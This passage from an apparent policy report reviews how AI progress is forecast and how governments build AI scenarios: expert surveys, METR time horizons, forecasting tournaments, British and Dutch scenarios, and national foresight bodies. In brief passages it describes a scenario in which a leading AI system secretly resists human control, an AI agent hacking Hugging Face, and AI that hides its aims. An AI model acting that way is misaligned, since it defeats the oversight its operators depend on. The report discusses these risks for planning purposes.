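The largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023, had 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by certain years, and others estimated the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers, combined the curves, and found the year in which the combined probability passed 50%. For machines that outperform humans at every task, that year was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier.

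The researchers' date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that are better than people at every task. Part of the gap may reflect the time firms would need to put such machines to work. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AI forecasting for RAND, also treat the gap as evidence that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Trained forecasters usually answer narrower questions, and the organisers score them afterwards. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 25% to an event that happened scores 0.56, someone who gave it 7% scores 0.86, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, so they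 have no reason to exaggerate.

In a prediction market, a contract might pay £1 if an event happens, so a price of 30p implies a probability of roughly 30%. Prices are a poor guide to the probability of distant events because traders' money is tied up until the contract pays. If safe investments earn 5% a year, a trader who is certain that a contract will pay £1 in twenty years should offer only 38p for it. Metaculus, a website where people compete on accuracy without buying contracts, avoids that problem. But its questions need precise criteria, which are usually easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI, so its forecast dates for AGI tend to be earlier than those from surveys.

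A model based on computing power estimates how many operations it would take to train a human-level system, often from the capacity of the human brain, and then when a developer could afford that many. Suppose training the system takes 10,000 times as many operations as today's largest training run. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, developers could train the system in 6.6 years. If better algorithms also make each operation three times as useful every year, that falls to 3.7 years. But estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and if the requirement is a million times today's largest run, the times become 10 and 5.6 years.

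Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Its central date has moved earlier as analysts put in newer data, much like the dates from the other methods:

| Method and target | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys: machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (survey of 2022) | 2047 (survey of 2023) |
| Metaculus: AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
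| Cotra's model: AI that transforms the economy | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with data up to 2025) |

Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more convincing because separate methods agree on it. But the methods are not very independent, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all follow the same news about the same models. A long run of revisions in one direction is also a sign of error, because forecasters who expect to bring their date forward again next year should do it now. Most of these groups seem to have reacted too slowly. The 2047 figure is three years old, and the researchers who gave it were used to models that could handle programming tasks of a few minutes.

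The history of AI forecasting also gives reason to be cautious about overestimating progress. One analysis found that people tended to predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were asked. The 2023 forecast of 2047, then 24 years away, fits that pattern. Another analysis, of 95 predictions, found experts' dates indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed.

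### The 2022 tournament

The best test of AI forecasts so far comes from a tournament on catastrophic risks that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate.

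Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks. A fourth question was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
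|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If an expert gives an event a 25% chance and it happens, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because a quarter of such events should happen. All four events happened, which is stronger evidence of error, but the errors are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have done badly on every row. Some of the surprise came within months of the tournament's end, when GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, close to the level of human experts.

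The superforecasters did poorly on these questions. They are good at starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting cautiously, which works well for elections and wars but seems to have made them too conservative about a field that changes as fast as AI. The experts did better, though not well, so a foresight unit would want both kinds of people and should expect them to disagree.

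The institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, who answer questions roughly once a month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Frequent questions let the institute see how quickly people change their minds, which a single tournament cannot show. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the panel put it at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

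AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that about a year later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Because a person took part, whether AI "solved" the problem is still arguable. But few of the panel's sceptics can have been thinking of that distinction when they doubted that AI would do so within fifteen years.

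### Extrapolating METR's measurements

The trend that AI forecasters cite most often is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

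P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, for example, the agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on about another third.

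The Government Office for Science's figures for task length come from METR. They rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or roughly one every 3.1 months.

The end point agrees with METR's data, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). But METR's growth rates are slower. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated a doubling time of about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025.

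METR gets a slower rate partly because it fits a line to many models, while the calculation from the British figures uses only the first and the last. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days and reached 12 hours in February 2026, it would have been about 18 minutes in March 2024, and not 4. So the British figures begin with a model below METR's trend, end with one above it, or both. Extending each rate from 12 hours in February 2026 shows how much the choice matters:

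| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two British figures | 3.1 months | 92 hours | 68 working weeks |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 4.3 months | 51 hours | 14 working weeks |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 6.5 months | 32 hours | 4 working weeks |

Which of these rates holds makes little difference to plans for the next few months. Over two years, it determines whether a planner should prepare for AI that can do a month's work or AI that can do more than a year's.

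Later measurements do not show which rate was right. For April 2026, the three rates give horizons of 19, 17 and 15 hours. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This is slight evidence against the slowest rate, but it does not show which of the other two is more accurate. METR had known it would reach this limit, because by January the newest models failed only a few of its tasks.

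In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress was still exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker when the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

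The early part of the growth may also have been easier than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. The increase from 4 to 30 minutes accounts for 2.9 of the 7.5 doublings. If models made that increase almost at once, the remaining 4.6 doublings took nearly the whole 23 months, or about five months each. This assumption is extreme, but it shows why the early doublings are a poor guide to the later ones.

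The harshest comparison uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with estimates of METR's time horizon derived from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and Naam says the gap is growing. METR would probably not be surprised, because it has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. Ministers therefore can't rely on METR's chart to predict when AI could run a benefits office.

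### Why RAND calls the field immature

According to the RAND review, the basic problem with AGI forecasts is that nobody can check them, because AGI has not arrived. Forecasters can build a track record on short-term questions, such as next year's score on a benchmark, but skill at those may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future. Other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models based on computing power or to find errors in them, as they would in climate science.

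Benchmarks also become less informative over time. MMLU was meant to challenge AI for years, but many leading models soon scored in the high 80s, where a difference of a few points no longer shows which model is better. Some models may also have been trained on the questions. When researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. A forecaster who correctly predicts a benchmark score may therefore have predicted only how well companies would prepare for the test.

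Sarma and colleagues try to reduce confusion over definitions by separating three events: a company first has a system with a given ability, people use it widely, and its effects appear in the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Officials should therefore ask for a separate date for each event.

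AI companies often fund, supply or take part in the work that assesses them, which makes independence a problem. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not know this. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard and released a different version. RAND's review illustrates how hard it is to keep a distance from the companies, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its prose. Its human authors checked the facts and found no consistent bias, but they say the models may share blind spots.

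Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation, but chip companies then used it as a schedule for their investments, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Collingridge's hedging circle works the same way. A forecast of rapid AI progress can attract the money that makes progress rapid, or lead a government to slow it down. In the second case the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful, so a foresight unit should record what it expected to happen if nobody acted on its warning.

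### What outsiders cannot see

Even careful forecasters may rely on inaccurate data. Researchers outside the AI companies have long estimated how much computing power each model took to train, and the AI Act and many forecasts rely on such figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws that persuaded many people to watch computing power. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms have been the main source of recent progress.

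Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced for their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that companies usually keep such numbers from their competitors. It also reports a warning by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations had failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure leaves some doubt about the strongest models, because "most" could exclude Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out.

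Overestimating the computing power behind a model distorts forecasts in two ways. Analysts credit computing power with gains that came from algorithms, which are harder to observe and predict. They also underestimate how much further a company could go by using more of its chips for a single training run. Anthropic has plenty of chips. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Outsiders can follow that total fairly well, but they can't easily tell how much of it goes to training, experiments or serving customers.

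Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, two weeks after OpenAI published its own. Loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage, but it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. The charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), and the latest is clearly more capable than the best one on sale. Forecasts that extend trends from public models therefore use data that is several months old.

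Access to a company's internal research can change forecasts quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Tom Davidson, who built a well-known model of how AI might accelerate AI research, had not expected this and now expects full automation of that research considerably sooner (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). He is only moderately more confident that automation would set off an explosion in capabilities, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

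METR's finding is compatible with Naam's. Researchers can work much faster with an AI that handles only short tasks reliably, if they divide the work into small pieces and check the results. But outsiders cannot fully judge METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be read in several ways. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material, which is better than a company's own summary. Still, Anthropic chose its examiner and controlled what the public saw. A government body with a legal right to the same records could examine them without Anthropic's consent.

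### Forecasts of harm

People have tested forecasts of what AI can do far more often than forecasts of the harm it will cause. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. Months of structured argument, with rewards for persuading the other side, hardly brought the two groups closer together. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for a long time.

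The superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks are a reason to re-examine their estimate of extinction risk, though they don't show that it is too low. A forecast of harm multiplies the chance that AI acquires some ability by the chance that harm follows if it does. Someone who thinks these are 10% and 4% will put the overall risk at 0.4%. Once AI has the ability, they should raise that tenfold, to 4%, even if they have learned nothing new about the harm itself. They might then lower that estimate if time passes without harm, as some people did after the release of GPT-5.5.

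The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of conditional question in a 2025 study of biological risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests soon suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% estimate is now much more relevant because most of them were badly wrong about when AI would reach this capability.

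But it is almost impossible to tell by waiting whether the annual risk is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it is only very weak evidence for the lower. It would take 57 such years in a row to halve the odds of the higher estimate relative to the lower, and by then neither estimate would apply to the AI systems in use.

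More frequent and less severe events are easier to learn from. A foresight unit could forecast how many hospitals will lose access to their records because of a cyberattack next year, or how much voice-cloning fraud banks will report, and check the forecast within months. This would show whether the unit's staff can use a model's test results to predict events outside the laboratory, which AI forecasters have hardly any record of doing. Even accurate forecasts of this kind would not validate an estimate of extinction risk.

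### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon do much of this work. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it research a question step by step, consult several sources and settle on a probability. One founder told Alexander that such a system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This is an anecdote from someone with a product to sell, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it.

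Metaculus runs a more careful comparison. It gives the same new questions to AI systems and to ten professional forecasters, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best AI systems scored against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
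|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, but people still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so choosing the right systems also matters a great deal.

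Other results are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment, which employs many of the original superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summaries overstate how soon its panel expected AI to outperform human forecasters. It recommends combining people with AI. The company has an obvious interest in that recommendation, but the Metaculus results do not contradict it.

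For a small foresight unit, the main attraction of AI forecasting is the number of questions it can cover. A dozen analysts can carefully answer perhaps a few hundred questions a year, while an AI system could update thousands of forecasts every night and alert someone when a probability jumps. The analysts could then spend their time deciding what to ask. However, nearly all of the AI systems' good scores come from questions that resolve within months, and the systems have no better record than people on AGI or rare disasters.

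Using AI models as forecasters also raises the problem of independence again. If a government used Claude to forecast how dangerous the next Claude will be, it would be relying on the company it was trying to watch, and the model would have no more access than other outsiders to what Anthropic had kept secret. Using models from several developers would help a little, but they learn from much the same text and may all make the same errors. A unit could check whether they do by scoring each model separately, alongside its own staff, on questions about AI.

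## How AI scenarios are built and used

Forecasters have underestimated AI over periods of only two or three years, so officials who must plan further ahead often use scenarios instead. The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios, made in 2023 and 2026. Enough has happened since 2023 to judge how well the first set has lasted.

### From 32 combinations to five

British officials made the first set quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how they worked with more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government:

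1. They listed 27 factors that were both important and highly uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": what AI will be able to do, who will control it, how safe it will be, how widely people will use it, and how far countries will co-operate.
2. For each uncertainty they wrote two plausible extremes for 2030. Big technology companies might control access to AI, for example, or it might be open to start-ups and independent developers. Two extremes on each of five uncertainties give 2^5 = 32 combinations.
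3. They compared every extreme with every other and removed the combinations that did not make sense together, which left 13.
4. The experts voted for the five that they found most varied and interesting, and the officials wrote a full story for each.

Most of the narrowing comes from comparing the extremes in this way, a technique known as morphological analysis. The experts compare 40 pairs, each of which occurs in eight of the 32 combinations. If they decide that very capable AI cannot coexist with open access, they rule out eight futures at once. A few mistaken judgements could therefore exclude the future that actually happens.

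The Government Office for Science added job losses as a sixth uncertainty in its June 2026 scenarios, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Staff from 13 departments and agencies joined the workshops, and the outside reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Four of the five scenarios derive from the first set, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new.

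| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Co-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows after 2028, people limit what AI may do, and the economy gains little | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, freely downloadable models almost catch up with the best, and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
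| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people still direct it, and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits leave Britain | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores run from the lowest to the highest outcome that the office considers plausible for 2030, so even AI with a capability score of 1 writes nearly all code. The scores are rough. The office gives Slow Burn an access score of 3 in the main text and 2 in an annex.

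### Testing one policy in two futures

In a stress test, officials ask how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. Suppose a ministry plans to retrain 50,000 office workers a year who have lost their jobs to AI. The course would teach them to supervise and audit AI systems, a payroll tax would fund it, and only people who have been laid off could apply.

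In Slow Burn, the plan works fairly well. Job losses are limited to junior and routine work, mostly in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. Auditing AI is one of the few new kinds of job, though there may not be 50,000 openings a year. But some companies stop hiring juniors instead of laying anyone off, and graduates who have never had a job cannot apply for the course.

In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and the plan fails. Britain has a workforce of about 35 million, so a rise of three percentage points would put about a million more people out of work, some twenty times the number of places on the course. The payroll tax would raise less just as demand for the course grew. Most new jobs need manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the ministry would be training people for the wrong work. Entry-level hiring also collapses,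 and the young people affected still cannot apply.

The eligibility rule causes trouble in both futures and would cost little to change, so the ministry should change it now. It could keep the scheme at its present size but plan to expand it and add courses in care work or construction if a set trigger is met, such as a 25% fall in entry-level vacancies within a year. The officials could find the faulty rule without estimating probabilities, but they would need estimates to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

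The Government Office for Science recommends two other exercises. In "backcasting", officials describe the future they want and work backwards to identify the steps that would lead to it. In the other, they test a plan against a shock, such as the failure of safety checks that the government and AI companies had agreed on.

### What the British scenarios leave out

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. This discourages officials from planning only for the most likely future, but readers may infer probabilities from how the scenarios are arranged rather than from evidence about AI. Someone who treats all five scenarios as equally likely will put the chance of a slowdown at 40%, because two of the five describe one. The office also sorts the scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, and someone who treats those three cases as equally likely will put the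 chance of a slowdown at 33%.

The office also assumes that the British government adopts no new policies, so that officials can add their own and compare the results. For the first set, this ruled out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Augmented Growth adds balance but comes close to breaking the rule. Its safety standards come from an agreement between allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that Britain belongs to. An official who used this scenario to test a British plan for such an agreement would be assuming part of the plan's success.

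Ending the stories in 2030 keeps them concrete, but they cover only four years from publication, which is too short for slow projects such as building a nuclear power station in Britain. The 2030 end date also leaves the worst outcome out of the main story. In Take-Off, an AI system that resists human control is already running critical services by 2030, but the devastating harm it might do appears only in a short outlook to 2040.

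No scenario in the new set combines very capable AI with wide access. The first set had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which developers released powerful but unreliable open-source models. The office merged it into Take-Off because both concerned AI that does not do what its operators intend. But in Take-Off the main developers have stopped releasing powerful open-source models, and in Open Frontier, where access is widest, AI is at the bottom of the capability range. The office reports that downloadable models match the best closed ones after about three months. A department worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons should therefore write the missing scenario itself.

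### Comparing both sets with events

Within about two years, AI had passed the low end of the range covered by the first set of scenarios. At that end, AI in 2030 would improve gradually and only respond to requests, under human supervision. By early 2026, companies were selling agents that could plan and complete long tasks with little help. In AI Disappoints, the scenario closest to the low end, investors were looking for the next big development, but actual capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The officials were more accurate about the trends they considered fairly certain. Models kept improving, and a few companies stayed at or near the front.

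Slow publication made the first set less useful. It is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. In those 15 months, developers introduced models that reason step by step before answering, and DeepSeek released R1, which surprised policymakers in Washington. The Government Office for Science had hoped that businesses and local authorities would also use the scenarios, but by publication the evidence was more than a year old.

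The 2026 set starts from a much higher level, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Parts of it already look dated. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI far outperforms experts in mathematics by 2030. AI Forecast Ledger reported that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This suggests that AI may reach that level years sooner. It does not rule out Slow Burn or Open Frontier, where progress slows only after 2028, but the slowdown would have to be sharp for AI in 2030 to be as limited as they describe.

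In July 2026, a month after the new scenarios came out, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. The agent resembles the rogue systems in the Open Frontier scenario, but the year's progress in mathematics fits the faster scenarios better. The office had expected the real future to mix elements of different scenarios.

### How scope decides which risks appear

The Dutch think tank Clingendael asked a narrower question for the Netherlands' intelligence service and its digital infrastructure authority: how might AI affect national security in the next three to five years? Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025), in *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, started from two uncertainties, whether the Netherlands has access to the latest AI and whether AI becomes part of almost everything. That gave four futures. They dropped the one most like the present and wrote stories about the others:

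- Open-source AI is available to everyone, including terrorists, and a swarm of AI-guided drones strikes five container ships in the port of Rotterdam.
- AI agents are everywhere. Hospitals sort emergency patients automatically, and sudden technical breakthroughs keep upsetting the military balance.
- Only the United States and China have highly advanced AI, and Europe has to do what its supplier wants.

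A port authority would probably find the first story more useful than any of the British scenarios. But Gomes and colleagues exclude AGI and classify even today's language models as "narrow" AI. In their futures, people misuse AI, depend on it or suffer from its biases, but there is little room for a system that outwits its operators. The short horizon does not explain this, because three to five years from November 2025 runs to late 2030 and the British Take-Off scenario begins in 2029. An intelligence service that relied only on the Dutch stories would have little reason to ask how to detect an AI system that hides its aims.

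Gomes and colleagues also propose a minister for digital affairs in the prime minister's office, with a permanent foresight function and one or two officials from every other ministry. That minister's office could commission a second set of scenarios with a different scope, which a single project for two clients is unlikely to do.

The wording of a question can narrow the range of risks too. In the 2024 Policy Delphi survey of 29 European specialists, Ojanen and colleagues asked which risks were most prominent for democratic societies and let people choose up to three from a list of eight. The concentration of power in AI companies came first with 55%, ahead of disinformation with 45%, while only 23% chose the safety and security of advanced AI. Several participants wrote that near- and medium-term harms worried them more than existential risk. But the question was about democracy, so the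 low figure does not show that the panel thought advanced AI was safe.

Unlike the British scenarios, the survey gives a rough idea of what experts expect. Ojanen and colleagues found that 86% of respondents wanted strong global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. A plan that works only in Augmented Growth, the scenario with the strongest co-operation, therefore depends on something far more experts want than expect, although an agreement between allies would be easier to reach than a global one. On another question, 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Some respondents also wanted the EU's AI Office to have more resources and a mandate for foresight and horizon scanning.

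These figures come from only 22 people, and the survey shows little about how they might change their minds. In a conventional Delphi, the same experts see the group's answers and then revise their own. Here, only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had taken part in the first, and the researchers gave them only a general summary of the earlier results. The researchers chose this design to collect a wider range of views, so it is better suited to finding policy options than to measuring agreement.

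### AI tools in foresight work

AI can now help with the reading, sorting and drafting that make up much of the work of building scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their foresight work. Of those users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. Most used it for simple research tasks, where it made them perhaps 10–15% faster. A few had built AI agents into the whole process.

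Their most common complaint, at 30%, was that the results were unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% mentioned hidden sources and reasoning, which forced them to spend time checking, and 10% mentioned a bias towards English-language, Western and historical material. Practitioners also found that AI performed poorly on unlikely signals and possible disruptions because it draws on existing knowledge. This is a serious weakness in horizon scanning, which aims to notice what others have not yet written about.

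Only 53% of public-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Confidentiality rules also often prevent officials from giving an AI system their most useful documents. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that several practitioners feared losing their skills as they handed over more of the work to AI.

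The survey collected opinions from members of foresight networks and did not test the quality of anyone's scenarios. AI has also improved a great deal since mid-2025, as forecasting contest results show, so the complaints about reliability are probably partly out of date. The confidentiality problem remains unless a government runs the models on its own secure computers.

AI may be more useful for finding what a group of experts has overlooked than for writing the final scenarios. Six uncertainties with two extremes each give 64 combinations, too many for a workshop to discuss properly. An AI system could draft a page on each in an afternoon, and people could then look for plausible futures that the five chosen scenarios do not cover, such as very capable AI with open access. Some practitioners already use AI to look for extreme scenarios and blind spots.

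### Can anyone score a scenario?

The main criticism of scenarios is that nobody can prove them wrong. Suppose a story has six independent elements, each with a 50% chance of coming true. The chance that all six do is 1 in 64, so the story as a whole will almost certainly not happen. But about three of the elements probably will, and its writers can point to those afterwards.

Details also make a story more persuasive, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability. The drones over Rotterdam could likewise make the scenario seem more probable to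 a Dutch minister.

Readers may also choose the scenarios that fit what they already believe. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its officials interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the stories were credible and complete. The assumption of high capability may well be right, but without the two slower scenarios, the officials could not test what would happen to a hospital that cut staff because it expected AI that never became reliable enough. One remedy is to have each group of officials defend the scenario they find least plausible.

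The Government Office for Science replies that scenarios are meant to expose blind spots and challenge assumptions, not to predict the future. The retraining example supports this, because the ministry would have improved its eligibility rule even if neither scenario came true. But someone could give the same defence of scenarios that improved nothing, so a government should at least record which plans its officials changed after using scenarios.

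Officials can also score parts of a scenario against what happens. The office advises them to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching. In the Transformation Economy scenario, for example, downloadable models are about 18 months behind the best closed ones, while the office estimates that the present gap is about three months. A foresight unit could publish the probability that the gap will exceed a year by the end of 2028, then score that forecast when the date arrives. If the gap stayed at three months, officials would have a reason to give the scenario less weight and to start work on the missing one, in which anyone can download very capable AI.

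## Foresight institutions in Finland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada

Finland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada have each maintained some form of national foresight for about thirty years. This continuity matters because a team that publishes a forecast for the end of 2028 must still exist then to score it. None of the four countries set up its main foresight body with AI in mind, so their experience shows how much general foresight work helps once AI becomes urgent.

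| Test | Finland | Singapore | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A report on the future in every parliamentary term | Scenarios and risk scanning for the whole government | Long-term advice to departments, with no law behind it | Studies of emerging issues for the federal civil service |
| Skilled staff | Officials in every ministry, a central unit and a separate fund | Central teams, with training at the civil service college | A central team that can draw on AISI's engineers | A central team that has also trained hundreds of officials |
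| Access to information | Ministries' knowledge and expert hearings | Close to the prime minister and the security agencies | AISI tests models before their release | Requests and contacts from departments |
| Regular output | Every four years, with shorter studies in between | Reports, training and a conference every two years | AI scenarios in 2025 and 2026 | Studies, on no fixed timetable |
| Route to a decision | A resolution of Parliament that the government must answer | A network of senior officials | Voluntary for scenarios, direct to the prime minister for AISI | A committee of top civil servants |

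### Finland

A deep recession in the early 1990s made Finnish ministries, companies and researchers take foresight seriously, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), which the Government Office for Science commissioned to compare eight countries with Britain. Finland's Parliament created a temporary Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. Its 17 members are MPs from both government and opposition parties. Their main business is a report on the future that the government owes Parliament in every electoral term, and the latest round shows how they make ministers respond:

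1. In September 2025 the government published Finnish Government's *Part 1 of the Government Report on the Future* (2025), which describes four possible worlds in 2045. Officials from all the ministries prepared it together.
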